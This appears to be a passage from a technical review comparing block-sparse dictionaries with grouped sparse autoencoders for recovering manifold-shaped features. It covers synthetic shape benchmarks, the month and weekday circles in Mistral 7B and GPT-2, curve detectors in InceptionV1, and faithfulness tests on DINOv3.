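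None of these changes solves the problem from the permutation test. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, studied the Grassmannian version on synthetic shapes and found that some shapes were still split, almost always across two blocks. They followed 83 such pairs of blocks through training. Both blocks began to specialise in the same shape around the third pass through the data. Their subspaces first became more similar, then moved apart until they were nearly perpendicular. By then each block covered variation that the other missed, so the training objective did not favour removing either one.

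Jerpelea and Ananthram say they do not fully understand why this happens. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent it, and allowing more active blocks made it worse. But across ten training runs with different random starting points, every shape ended up in a single block at least once. The outcome therefore seems to depend more on the starting point than on the shape.

They ran into the same difficulty when they mixed blocks of one, two and three directions, hoping that each feature would settle in a block of the right size. They calculated that the best assignment would have a lower loss than blocks of equal size, but training never reached it. With plain selection by norm, the larger blocks were selected too often. Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's size favoured the smallest blocks, and two other rules also failed. Once a feature had settled in a block, moving it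 would have raised the loss for a long time, as in the shuffled Group SAE.

Their partial remedy for splitting, Tournament Top-K, stops similar blocks from firing together. It goes through the blocks from the largest norm down and skips any block that overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. If two blocks share a shape, each must sometimes reconstruct it without the other, so both learn more of the shape and their overlap grows. If the overlap passes a second, higher threshold, the block that has won more often permanently excludes the other. The rule starts only after about 16 passes through the data, because many blocks that overlap early in training later settle on different shapes. On synthetic data in which concepts tend to occur together, Tournament Top-K raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90.

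Chang and Krutsylo instead use labels to initialize the blocks. They find the main directions in the activations of image patches that show a certain type of object, and use these as the initial directions of one block. Extra loss terms then encourage a block to respond to the object and reconstruct what distinguishes it from the background. They compared this with a vanilla BSF that had the same extra losses but neither the label-based initialization nor their adaptive loss weights. Without being told which method had produced each block, language models judged whether pairs of image regions that strongly activated a block shared a specific meaning. The average score was 93.4 percent with the full method and 67.9 percent without those two parts. This suggests that a good initialization helps, but it requires object labels in advance, and these dictionaries were originally meant to find concepts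 that nobody had thought to label.

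## Tests on synthetic data with known shapes

Nobody knows which manifolds are active in a real activation or what each one contributes to it, so researchers build artificial activations from shapes they choose, which lets them score exactly how well a method recovers those shapes. Two benchmarks from 2026 use such data. In April, Bhalla and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs and grouped their latents afterwards. In June, Fel and colleagues compared block dictionaries with an SAE whose latents they did not group. Neither team ran a grouped SAE and a block dictionary on the same data, though a smaller study from August did.

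The two benchmarks generate data in much the same way. The shapes are line segments, circles, flat disks, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, helices and Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets). Each shape lies in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space, and each data point is the sum of one point from each of four shapes. Both teams first centre every shape and rescale it to the same typical size. Otherwise a Swiss roll, whose coordinates reach about 14, would take up most of an SAE's latents, and a circle of radius 0.5 would look like noise.

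| | Bhalla and colleagues | Fel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shapes | 48 | 128 |
| Line segments among them | 6 | 64 |
| Sum of embedding dimensions | 126 | about 237 |
| Shapes active at once | 4 | 4 |
| Training points | 2 million | 300,000 |
| Passes through the data | 10 | a few hundred |
| Noise | almost none | none |

The 48 shapes need 126 dimensions in total, slightly fewer than the space has. A fixed linear map could separate them exactly, even though their subspaces are not perpendicular. The benchmark therefore does not quite require superposition, whereas the later benchmark, with 128 shapes, does.

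### Capture and grouping work best at different sparsities

Bhalla and colleagues trained nine TopK SAEs with 512 latents each, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active at once. They scored capture with the restricted $R^2$, a measure of how well a few selected latents reconstruct one shape. It was highest when about four latents could be active, and lower with fewer or more.

Four latents is surprisingly few, because four active shapes have a combined 10.5 embedding dimensions on average, and four latents cannot supply all the coordinates. If each active shape gets one non-negative latent at a time, the best two latents for a circle point in opposite directions and explain at most half of its variance. The peak is therefore the best of the nine settings, but the SAE may still have captured the shapes poorly.

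Two other measures track how the representation changes as more latents are allowed to be active. Support size is the number of latents that fire on at least 10 percent of a shape's points, not counting weak activations. Receptive field spread is the average distance between the points on which a typical latent fires, divided by the average distance between points on the whole shape. On a circle, the spread is about 0.73 for a latent that fires on half of the points and about 0.40 for one that fires on a quarter. Bhalla and colleagues found that unrelated shapes shared latents when very few latents were active, and that dilution occurred when many were.

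They then fitted Ising couplings to the latents' on-off states and sorted the latents into groups. The couplings formed clean blocks that matched the true shapes when about 8 to 16 latents could be active. Below this range, shared latents blurred the blocks, and above it the blocks broke into fragments. The best setting for grouping therefore differed from the best one for capture. Grouping plausibly worked best in this range because it allows roughly one active latent for each of the 10.5 coordinates.

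Bhalla and colleagues report that decoding each group on its own faithfully reproduced the geometry of all eight types of shape, without any labels. They show this only in figures, with no $R^2$ for the groups, and do not report how many of the 48 shapes were recovered in a single group or how many latents were in the wrong group. The experiment shows that grouping can work, but gives no score to compare with those of block dictionaries.

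The synthetic test was also easier than grouping latents on Llama. It had 512 latents and so about 131,000 couplings to estimate, compared with 537 million for the Llama SAE. Bhalla and colleagues chose the active shapes at random, so the data hardly tested whether the Ising model can discount concepts that merely tend to appear together. The groups also fragmented under dilution, the regime in which Bhalla and colleagues place the SAEs they trained on Llama.

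### Block dictionaries on 128 shapes

Fel and colleagues matched each shape with the block whose firing best predicts when the shape is present. They decoded this block alone and compared the result with the shape's true contribution, using only the data points that contain the shape. The score uses the restricted $R^2$ formula, with one block in place of the selected latents. As a ceiling, they used an oracle that is given the active subspaces and fits each data point to them by least squares.

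| Method | Mean $R^2$ per shape |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.99 |
| Three block-sparse featurizers (BSFs) | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers, repaired | 0.88 |
| SMixAE, repaired | 0.85 |
| SMixAE | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE, best few latents | 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 |

Half of the shapes are line segments, which need only one direction and should suit an SAE well, so the SAE may score much worse on curved shapes than its overall average. Its average on curved shapes would be only 0.06 if it recovered every segment perfectly, and 0.26 if it scored 0.8 on segments. The block designs, however, must average at least 0.86 on curved shapes, even if their scores on segments are perfect.

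A high score shows that a block contains the whole shape, but the block may also contain other things. Suppose one block represents both a circle and an unrelated line segment. When the circle is present, the segment is also present only 3 times in 127, or 2.4 percent of the time. The block can reproduce the circle perfectly the rest of the time, so the score for the circle is still about 0.98. But a researcher who looked at everything the block responds to would find two unrelated concepts.

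Jerpelea and Ananthram found such merging on very similar data, with single blocks representing up to three line segments. The benchmark would penalise merging properly if it also counted the points where a block fires but its matched shape is absent.

### Two other designs and their repairs

The table includes two other methods with multidimensional units. One is SMixAE, which Francel introduced in 2026 to find manifolds in language models. Fel and colleagues describe an encoder that uses a LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative values, and feeds a set of small units called experts. Each expert compresses its input to a few coordinates. SMixAE then keeps the experts with the largest norms across a whole batch, so some data points can have more active experts than others.

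Fel and colleagues' repair makes the codes signed and selects a fixed number of experts for each data point. Selecting a fixed number suits the benchmark particularly well because every point contains exactly four shapes. On text, the number of active concepts probably varies from token to token, so selecting experts across a batch could work better.

The mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) is an older statistical model that Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, adapted to language models. It divides activation space into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation:

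$$x = \mu_c + W_c z + \varepsilon$$

A mixture of factor analysers (MFA) assigns each activation to one region $c$, with centre $\mu_c$, and gives it a position $z$ along that region's directions $W_c$. To locate and steer concepts, Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with up to 32,000 regions and ten directions per region. They found that a broad concept such as emotions typically covers several neighbouring regions.

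MFA therefore has the same basic problem with additive mixtures as subspace clustering. When several regions fit, the model gives each one a probability and averages their reconstructions with these probabilities as weights. The weights add up to one. Suppose that four perpendicular shapes are present, and that each has its own region centred at the origin. With equal weights, each shape comes back at a quarter of its true size, which gives an $R^2$ of

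$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 \approx 0.44$$

No other choice of weights does better on average. This rough estimate is close to the values Fel and colleagues measured, 0.38 for individual shapes and about 0.47 for whole data points.

Their repair keeps MFA's learned subspaces but adds their contributions together. For each data point, it selects the best-fitting subspaces and finds all their coordinates jointly by least squares, optionally after brief further training with block selection. This raised the score to 0.88. Fel and colleagues call the repair a heuristic because it abandons MFA's assumption that each point belongs to a single region. The improvement suggests that the learned subspaces were useful and that MFA mainly combined them in the wrong way, although the optional training makes it hard to tell how good they were originally.

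Both repairs make the methods more like BSFs, and both improve the scores. This is evidence that signed codes and block selection help on additive data. It's weaker evidence about language models, since the benchmark is additive by construction.

### What the SAE's score of 0.53 leaves out

The SAE in this benchmark is a vanilla BSF whose blocks have only one direction. Its levels can be negative, unlike those of an ordinary SAE, so two latents are enough to represent a circle exactly. For each shape, Fel and colleagues selected the latents that fit it best, up to the shape's embedding dimension (one for a segment, two for a circle and three for a sphere).

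Fel and colleagues' blog post describes this selection as an advantage for the SAE, which is true compared with scoring single latents. But an SAE that tiles a shape uses more latents than the embedding dimension, and the score ignores the extra ones.

For example, suppose an SAE represents a circle with eight evenly spaced signed latents, one of which is active at a time. Together, the eight latents explain 99 percent of the variance, but the best two explain only 25 percent because they are active on only a quarter of the circle. A score based on those two would correctly measure capture but greatly understate how much of the circle the SAE had preserved. Post hoc grouping is supposed to find all eight latents, and with perfect grouping the SAE would score 99 percent.

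The score of 0.53 is good evidence that the SAE did not capture the shapes compactly, but it doesn't show that blocks beat a grouped SAE. According to the blog post, post hoc analysis with an Ising model can regroup the fragments, though it takes extra compute. Fel and colleagues did not include this regrouping as a baseline.

Counting every latent might not close the gap, because even perfect grouping cannot restore information that the SAE has lost. SAEs with enough active latents preserved most of the variance in Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic experiments, but only about half of it in the earlier test with 1,600 circles.

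The limit on dimensions was also looser for blocks. Fel and colleagues say that the SAE's allowance gives each method exactly the dimensions that a shape needs. This holds for the SAE but not for the vanilla BSF, which performed best with blocks of four directions, although the average shape needs fewer than two and none needs more than three. A line segment therefore got one latent in the SAE but four directions in the BSF. The extra directions can also pick up other shapes, but as shown above, the metric barely penalises this.

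### How closely the data match the block model

Fel and colleagues generate data that closely follow the model from which they derive block sparsity, with independent, equally common shapes and no noise. The test is still useful because a method can fail even on data that fit its assumptions, as the Group SAE did. But success on these synthetic data cannot show that real activations have this structure.

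They also report each method at its best configuration, after trying different numbers of active blocks, dictionary widths and block sizes. This helps every method, including the SAE. On a real model, however, a researcher can't choose the settings that best recover the true shapes, because the true shapes are unknown.

The number of active blocks seems especially important. Each data point contains four shapes, and Jerpelea and Ananthram got the best results from the Grassmannian BSF with four active blocks. Recovery was worse with six, and with eight, no shape fitted into a single block. A researcher studying a language model does not know how many concepts are active on a token, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The group lasso design might be less sensitive because it does not fix the number of active blocks in advance, but Jerpelea and Ananthram tested only the Grassmannian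 version.

Their mean $R^2$ was also lower, at 0.77, compared with at least 0.93 for the same design in the original study. Their data matched the original benchmark in the number of shapes, line segments, dimensions, data points and active shapes, and they used 256 blocks of three directions, which should be generous. It isn't clear which differences in training or in the mix of shapes account for the lower score. In their ten training runs, the BSF almost always recovered segments, spheres, helices and tori, but its results for the other shapes varied from run to run.

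### Grouped SAEs and blocks on the same data

Jerpelea and Ananthram also ran the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two approaches. They trained an SAE with as many parameters as their BSF and the same number of active directions, with 12 active latents in the SAE and four active blocks of three in the BSF. They then grouped the SAE's latents with two methods that use firing statistics. One is ValuePCA, and the other uses partial correlations, which measure how strongly the levels of two latents are related after accounting for all other latents.

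They ran every method on two versions of the data. In one, concepts appear independently. In the other, some concepts tend to appear together.

| Method | Independent concepts | Correlated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| SAE without grouping | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE grouped with ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

When concepts are independent, grouping by partial correlation closes about 70 percent of the gap between the SAE and the BSF. The remaining gap of 0.12 is smaller than the difference of at least 0.16 between the two studies' scores for the same block design, so training details can matter more here than the choice between grouping and blocks. Comparing blocks with an ungrouped SAE greatly overstates their advantage.

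Correlated concepts are a bigger problem for grouping, because latents for different concepts then also fire together. The ValuePCA score fell almost to that of the ungrouped SAE. The score for partial correlations fell less, as expected of a measure that controls for other latents, but it still dropped by 0.06. The BSF's score did not change. Since concepts in real text are correlated, this is the best synthetic evidence so far that blocks recover shapes more reliably than grouping.

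The comparison's main gap is that it omits Ising couplings. Partial correlations are their counterpart for normally distributed data. Bhalla and colleagues argue that methods designed for such data give unreliable results on SAE latents, which are zero most of the time and never negative. If they are right, Ising grouping could do better than 0.59 on the correlated data. But Jerpelea and Ananthram mention trying Ising-style couplings on SAEs trained on vision models, without much success. They give no figures.

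There appears to be no published comparison of Ising-grouped SAEs and block dictionaries on the same data with the same metric. One would not be hard to run, and the 128 shapes would be a good starting point, along with versions that have correlated concepts, noise and a varying number of active shapes. Heavier superposition, as in the test with 1,600 circles, would show which approach degrades first.

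To compare the methods fairly, researchers should score the SAE on every latent in a group and match groups to shapes by the same rule they use for blocks. They should also choose the settings of both methods without looking at the true shapes, for example by reconstruction error at a fixed description length. To find the source of any errors, they could add a third condition in which they group the SAE's latents using the true shapes. If the SAE scored well with this ideal grouping but badly with Ising couplings, the grouping method would be at fault. If it scored badly with both, the SAE would have lost the shapes during training, and no grouping of its latents could recover them.

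## Tests on known shapes in trained networks

Testing a dictionary on a trained network requires a shape already established by other means. Tests of block dictionaries have mainly used the circle of months in language models and the orientation of curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014.

### The month circle in Mistral 7B

Dalili and Mahdavi looked for the months in an ordinary SAE and in their own block dictionary, SASA, both for layer 8 of Mistral 7B. They first selected every SAE latent and SASA block that fired on at least 20 percent of the occurrences of some month's name and on fewer than 1 percent of background tokens. This left 77 latents and 8 blocks.

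They then used PCA to find the ring of months in the activations, after removing what all months share within each sentence. For every point on the ring, they identified the selected latent and the selected block whose contributions reach furthest in that point's direction. Twelve of the 77 latents reached furthest for at least one point, compared with two of the eight blocks. On month names, those 12 latents accounted for 28 percent of the activity of all 77, and the two blocks accounted for 67 percent of the activity of all eight. In the stronger block, the average positions of the twelve months form a complete ring in calendar order. By comparison, the Group SAE of 2024 had spread GPT-2's month circle over nearly 20 blocks.

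The two percentages are not quite comparable, because a latent's activity is its level, while a block's activity is the length of its code vector. A block that uses several coordinates therefore counts for less than separate latents at the same levels. This difference could favour either method, depending on whether the two leading blocks spread their codes over more coordinates than the other six.

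The contrast also shrinks after accounting for the size of the units. The two leading blocks are 25 percent of the eight blocks and have 2.7 times an equal share of the activity. The 12 leading latents are 16 percent of the 77 latents and have 1.8 times an equal share. But each block has eight directions, so the two blocks contain 16 directions, compared with 12 for the latents. By this measure SASA is no more compact than the SAE, though it has the advantage of already grouping its directions into blocks.

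The dictionaries differed in other ways too. The SAE has 65,536 latents, about 285 of them active per token, and was trained with an L1 penalty on a billion tokens. SASA has half as many directions, 80 of them active, and was trained on half as much data. The SAE's greater width and L1 penalty would probably make it split the months further anyway.

None of the paper's baselines is a clustered SAE, although its SAE comes from Engels and colleagues, who had recovered the month circle from it two years before SASA by clustering decoder directions. Grouped SAE latents can therefore show this circle too, but nobody seems to have scored that cluster against the SASA block.

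Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the decoder directions of the same SAE, with the same cosine threshold of 0.5, but only to measure redundancy. They divided the number of latents in each cluster by the number of principal components needed to explain 80 percent of the variance among their directions. The median ratio was 1.67 for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for a GPT-2 SAE. Perpendicular directions have no redundancy but would still give a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5, so the redundancy within Mistral's clusters is modest.

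### Steering with the month and weekday blocks

Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether these subspaces affect what Mistral 7B writes. For months and for weekdays, they chose the block whose norm best separates the names from other tokens. Their prompts contain a sentence that names a month or weekday, followed by the same sentence cut off just before the name. Normally the model gives month names a total probability of 86.1 percent at that point. When they removed the activation's component in the month block's subspace at the first mention of the month, the probability fell to 40.9 percent. For weekdays it fell from 90.0 to 45.2 percent. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension had no effect.

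In the reverse test, they replaced the month with an unrelated noun such as "lamp" and added the block's average contribution on month names. Adding it at twice its normal strength raised the probability of a month name from 5.6 to 78.7 percent. The weekday block had a similar effect, with a rise from 5.0 to 80.1 percent, while control vectors of the same length reached at most 11.3 percent.

So the blocks influence whether the model names a month or a weekday. But the experiments give little evidence about the circle, because the added vector is an average over months, which cancels most of the differences between them, and the score adds up the probabilities of all twelve names. A block with a single "this is a month" direction could pass both tests. Dalili and Mahdavi separately moved activations around the rings of months and days and found that the calendar predictions changed, but PCA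 alone can find those rings. They report no steering with SAE latents, grouped or single, so the results don't show that blocks steer better than SAE latents.

### Matched dictionaries on GPT-2

The comparison on GPT-2 is fairer because SASA and three kinds of SAE each had 24,576 directions, with 120 active per token, and all were trained on layer 7 activations from the same 300 million tokens. SASA grouped its directions into blocks of six. But only SASA had normalised inputs and a learning-rate warm-up.

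The main measure is absorption. Suppose an SAE has a latent for weekdays that fires on every day except Tuesday, because a separate Tuesday latent also supplies the general weekday direction. The Tuesday latent has absorbed part of the concept, and a researcher relying on the weekday latent would miss every Tuesday. To measure this, Dalili and Mahdavi train a probe to find a direction in the activations that detects the concept, then pick out the main units for that concept. Mean absorption is the contribution that other units make along this direction when the main ones fall short. Full absorption is the share of cases in which all the main units are off and another unit supplies at least 40 percent of the signal.

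SASA was tested on two benchmarks, one on the first letter of a word and one on ten families of concepts such as weekdays, countries, colours and animals. The table compares SASA with the best SAE on each measure.

| Measure | SASA | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption, concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
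| Full absorption, concept families (lower is better) | 10.9% | 25.0% |
| Predicting the family member from up to 6 directions | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Predicting the family member from up to 24 directions | 94.8% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| CE score | 98.7% | 99.7% |

A language model writes an explanation of what activates a unit, then uses it to predict which new texts will activate that unit. SASA may do worse because a block that covers many related values is harder to describe in a sentence. The CE score measures how well the model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations. The score is 0 percent when zeros replace the activations and 100 percent when the original activations are kept.

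On first letters, SASA had the lowest mean absorption in only four of the nine combinations of three dictionary widths and three sparsity levels, and the table shows the combination most favourable to it. This isn't surprising, because "starts with T" is a yes-or-no property that shouldn't need a block. On concept families, SASA had the lowest mean in all nine combinations, though in the widest and least sparse case its mean was 58.1 percent, against 58.6 percent for the next lowest.

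The family benchmark scores each SASA block as one unit but scores SAE latents individually. If a post hoc method grouped the weekday and Tuesday latents, and the benchmark scored the group as one unit, the absorption between them would disappear by definition. With 12,288 directions, 120 of them active, SASA's mean family absorption fell from 51.4 percent with blocks of two to 5.1 percent with blocks of eight, but the accuracy of predicting the family member from 24 directions barely changed, from 92.4 to 91.4 percent. Much of the improvement in absorption may therefore come from counting more directions as one unit.

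The prediction test measures whether a few units that detect a family also identify the member, such as which weekday a text mentions. Dalili and Mahdavi fit a linear classifier to the code of one SASA block or of up to six SAE latents. A unit is eligible only if it fires on at least half of the family's examples. This rule excludes latents that respond to only one member of a family, such as one that fires only on "March", although twelve such latents, one per month, would identify the month perfectly.

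In the sparsest setting, with 12,288 latents and 30 active, all three SAEs had exactly the same accuracy with up to 24 latents as with up to six, which suggests that few latents were eligible. A post hoc group could include the ineligible latents, so a grouped SAE might do much better than 68.9 percent.

### The cost in reconstruction

SASA's CE score of 98.7 percent is 1.3 points short of 100, a shortfall three to four times as large as those of the SAEs, which score about 99.7 percent. SASA has to activate directions six at a time, even for a concept that needs only one, while an SAE can activate each direction separately.

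The comparison above holds the number of active directions fixed. The results for dictionaries with 12,288 directions also allow a comparison at similar reconstruction quality. The first four rows below have similar CE scores, as do the last four.

| Dictionary | Active directions | CE score | Mean family absorption | Member prediction (up to 6 directions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASA | 120 | 98.5% | 25.5% | 78.2% |
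| Matryoshka SAE | 30 | 98.7% | 26.5% | 52.7% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 30 | 98.8% | 37.3% | 48.5% |
| TopK SAE | 30 | 98.7% | 46.8% | 51.6% |
| SASA | 240 | 99.3% | 36.6% | 68.0% |
| TopK SAE | 60 | 99.2% | 43.4% | 66.1% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 60 | 99.2% | 45.9% | 59.9% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 60 | 99.3% | 48.1% | 56.0% |

SASA still comes first in every comparison, but some of its leads nearly disappear. At the lower CE score, its family absorption is about the same as the Matryoshka SAE's, whose results varied widely between training runs. At the higher CE score, it leads the TopK SAE in member prediction by about two points. SASA's 120 active directions form only 20 active blocks, so a researcher has fewer units to inspect than with 30 latents.

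A block also need not match a single manifold. One GPT-2 block responds to weekdays, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six-dimensional code. When Engels and colleagues clustered SAE latents at the same layer, weekdays, months and years formed three separate clusters. Dalili and Mahdavi show a ring of months inside the block, which they obtained by fitting a linear projection that moves the months towards their calendar positions. With six coordinates and only twelve months, such a fit would explain about 55 percent of the variance even if the codes were random, so this ring is weaker evidence than the one in Mistral.

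### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons that respond to curves in 3b, an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. Each neuron has a preferred orientation and fires less as a curve turns away from it. They checked this on natural images, over 800 of which they labelled by hand, and on drawings of curves of varied orientation and radius. Together the neurons span the full 360 degrees, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations, help fill the gaps.

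In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on part of the same layer. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them. One neuron that responds to two orientations split mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one for both. With a stronger L1 penalty, the latent for both became weaker and the other two became stronger. Gorton calls the study a very early report and gives examples instead of a systematic test. The latents cover the circle of orientations more completely than the neurons do, but Gorton did not group them into one manifold.

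Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian block-sparse featurizer on InceptionV1 with blocks of 16 directions, far more than a circle needs. They then showed the network drawings of a curve at 1,800 orientations. A single block stayed active at every orientation, and its contribution traced one connected loop. To study the loop's shape, they split the contribution $m(\theta)$ at orientation $\theta$ into harmonics:

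$$m(\theta) = \bar{m} + \sum_{\omega \ge 1} \big( a_\omega \cos \omega\theta + b_\omega \sin \omega\theta \big)$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the average contribution, and $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ are vectors in the block's subspace. As the curve makes one full turn, harmonic $\omega$ goes round its own loop $\omega$ times. The first harmonic has a different value at every orientation, the second repeats every 180 degrees, and the third repeats every 120 degrees. The first four harmonics account for 59, 18, 12 and 7 percent of the variance in the block's contribution.

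This curve has intrinsic dimension 1, but its three harmonics can span six dimensions. If the harmonics trace circles in perpendicular planes, a block of three directions could capture at most about 68 percent of the variance.

### Why the harmonics needed a null test

A sum of harmonics can reproduce any closed curve exactly, so variance in the second and third harmonics is not evidence of anything by itself. Noise would also put variance there, and distortion from the block might too. Fel and colleagues therefore kept only the first harmonic of the block's input, replaced the rest (56 percent of the variance) with random noise of the same strength, and passed the result through the same block. The table gives the percentage of variance in each harmonic. Its last column is a rough calculation, not from their paper.

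| Harmonic | Network's response | Block's contribution | Null test (first harmonic plus noise) | Evenly spaced detectors (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.6 | 58.9 | 65.6 | 43.4 |
| 2 | 25.9 | 18.3 | 0.04 | 30.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 12.0 | 0.04 | 16.4 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 0.04 | 7.0 |

The second and third harmonics hold 470 and 314 times as much variance as in the null test. A noiseless input with only the first harmonic gave an output with only the first harmonic. It had to, because the block computes a linear function of its input while it stays active, and a linear function cannot create new harmonics. The second and third harmonics are therefore real and come from the network.

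However, the null is easy to beat, because random noise spreads its variance over about 900 harmonics, whereas any smooth curve has nearly all of its variance in the first few. The test rules out noise, but not the more ordinary explanation that the harmonics come from the curve detectors' narrow tuning.

The last column shows the shares expected in that case, assuming many evenly spaced detectors, each with a bell-shaped response of standard deviation $\sigma$. The share of harmonic $\omega$ is then proportional to $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2}$. With $\sigma$ set to 20 degrees to fit the data, the shares are close to those in the network's response. That width is plausible because a bell this wide falls to 8 percent of its peak at 45 degrees from its center, and Cammarata and colleagues found curves about 45 degrees from a neuron's preferred orientation among the images that left its activation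 close to zero.

In their blog post, Fel and colleagues describe the harmonics as previously undocumented symmetries that the model has learned. The harmonics may instead be another description of the tuning curves from 2020. Fel and colleagues also use the second harmonic to explain why some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees. Cammarata and colleagues had seen weak responses on the opposite side, which they call echoes, in two earlier layers but not in 3b. A second harmonic need not produce an echo. For example, $\cos\theta + \cos 2\theta$ equals 2 at the preferred orientation and 0 on the opposite side, so the second harmonic sharpens the main response.

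Grouped SAE latents could probably have shown both the ring and the harmonics. The sum of all the decoded curve latents would also trace a loop as the curve turned, and the same analysis would apply. The harmonics are visible even without a dictionary, and the second and third have larger shares in the network's own response than in the block. The block's contribution was to put the whole range of orientations into one unit during training.

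Neither Gorton nor Fel and colleagues report trying to group the curve latents. Grouping them would be a useful test of Ising couplings on latents that exclude each other, because latents for very different orientations should rarely fire at the same position in an image.

### The shortage of known shapes

Months, weekdays and curve orientations form closed loops that researchers knew about before they built the 2026 block dictionaries. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) mentions curve orientation as a dimension that Cammarata and colleagues had found by hand. The designers of block dictionaries could therefore choose test cases and block sizes knowing which shapes to expect. They could also use labels to pick out the right unit, as Dalili and Mahdavi did with month names, but a researcher looking for unknown concepts has no such labels.

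For curves, the ring itself is weak evidence. Turning a curve by 360 degrees gives the same image, so the contribution of any unit that responds smoothly to orientation has to return to its starting point. One block stayed active through the full rotation, which is more informative, but Fel and colleagues do not report how many other blocks also responded to the curves.

Weekdays are another weak example of ordinary features that jointly form a ring. *CLT Features Sharpen the Cyclical Day of Week Manifold*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features predict the outputs of several layers. The weekday averages formed a cleaner circle in the transcoder's features than in the raw activations or the model's output probabilities. However, the post describes the features as the result of a matrix multiplication plus a bias, which would usually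 preserve a circle whatever the transcoder had learned.

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* lists many reported shapes, including smooth surfaces of colours in image models and a tree of life in a genomic model. Most of these reports show that a network has some curved structure, but do not describe its exact form well enough to score a dictionary against it. A good test case needs a variable measured outside the network, and evidence that the network represents it in a particular shape.

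Two cases other than circles come close to a test on a known shape. One is the sphere of the night sky, where the correct positions are known from astronomers' coordinates. The other is geography. Dalili and Mahdavi found a single Mistral block that responds to place names, and they plotted its codes for 3,552 cities along with their countries and continents. Cities and countries fell into different regions of the plot. They did not test whether a city's position in the block matches its latitude and longitude, which would have given them a known two-dimensional shape with thousands of points.

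## Faithfulness to the model's activations and behaviour

A dictionary can be faithful to a network in several senses. One is low reconstruction error, meaning the dictionary's output is close to the original activation. Another is preserved performance, meaning the network, or a classifier that reads its activations, works about as well with the dictionary's output as with the original activation. The most demanding is causal correspondence, meaning the network uses the units the dictionary finds, so changing a unit changes the network's output predictably.

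A dictionary can succeed on one of these and fail on another. If the month circle accounts for 1 percent of the variance in the activations, a dictionary that misses it entirely can still reach an $R^2$ of 0.99. A shape can also be present without being useful. GPT-2, for example, has a circle of months but fails at calendar arithmetic.

### Why reconstruction error cannot settle the dispute

Bhalla and colleagues found dilution on average across Llama SAEs that explained 85 to 96 percent of the variance. An SAE can have equally low reconstruction error whether it uses four latents or forty to represent a circle.

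Larger blocks can also lower the error for reasons that have little to do with manifolds. Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries on DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, varying the number of blocks, the number active at once and the number of directions per block. The variance explained on held-out data rose with all three. With 32 active blocks, going from one direction per block to four raises the number of active coordinates from 32 to 128. A larger block can leave its extra directions unused, so increasing the block size cannot raise the lowest achievable error.

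The advantage reverses when the number of active directions is held fixed, as it did for SASA on GPT-2. The best possible SAE with signed levels is then at least as accurate as the best block dictionary, because it can choose each direction separately. Since the ranking depends on what is held fixed, Fel and colleagues compare dictionaries by description length.

### How much accuracy DINOv3 needs

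Reconstruction error is still useful as a minimum standard. To find out how much error is tolerable, Fel and colleagues trained linear probes (simple classifiers or predictors) on DINOv3's exact activations to classify images, label the objects in each part of a scene (segmentation), and estimate depth. They then gave the probes activations rounded more and more coarsely.

| Task | Measure | $R^2$ needed |
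|---|---|---|
| Classification | Correct ImageNet class | about 0.8 |
| Segmentation | Overlap with the true regions | about 0.8 |
| Depth estimation | Share of pixels within 25 percent of the true depth | about 0.9 |

Classification and segmentation hardly suffered down to an $R^2$ of 0.8, while depth estimation needed 0.9 to keep 95 percent of its accuracy.

These thresholds are probably too lenient for dictionaries. Rounding adds small errors to every coordinate, whereas a dictionary's errors can be concentrated on the concepts it lacks. At an $R^2$ of 0.95, a dictionary would meet all three thresholds even if it completely missed a shape that accounts for 5 percent of the variance. In addition, the activations come from DINOv3's final layer, so the probes measure what information is available, not how the network uses it.

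### Detecting classes with one block

Fel and colleagues also tested how well a single unit can detect an ImageNet class. They scored each unit by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. Blocks scored higher than SAE latents at every number of active units, and the gap widened as blocks got larger.

The comparison favours blocks. For each class and block, Fel and colleagues used labels to fit the direction inside the block that best separated the class from the others, whereas each SAE latent had one fixed direction. A block of four directions therefore has four weights to fit, which could raise its F1 even if the directions did not belong to one concept. One could fit a direction across a group of SAE latents in the same way, but they did not test this.

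With 64 active units, the activation maps of four-direction blocks were also about five times as smooth across an image as those of single latents. This fits the idea that blocks keep manifolds together. If neighbouring patches occupy different positions on a circle, separate latents switch on and off from patch to patch, while the block's norm stays the same. Adding up the activity of a suitable group of latents should similarly produce smoother maps.

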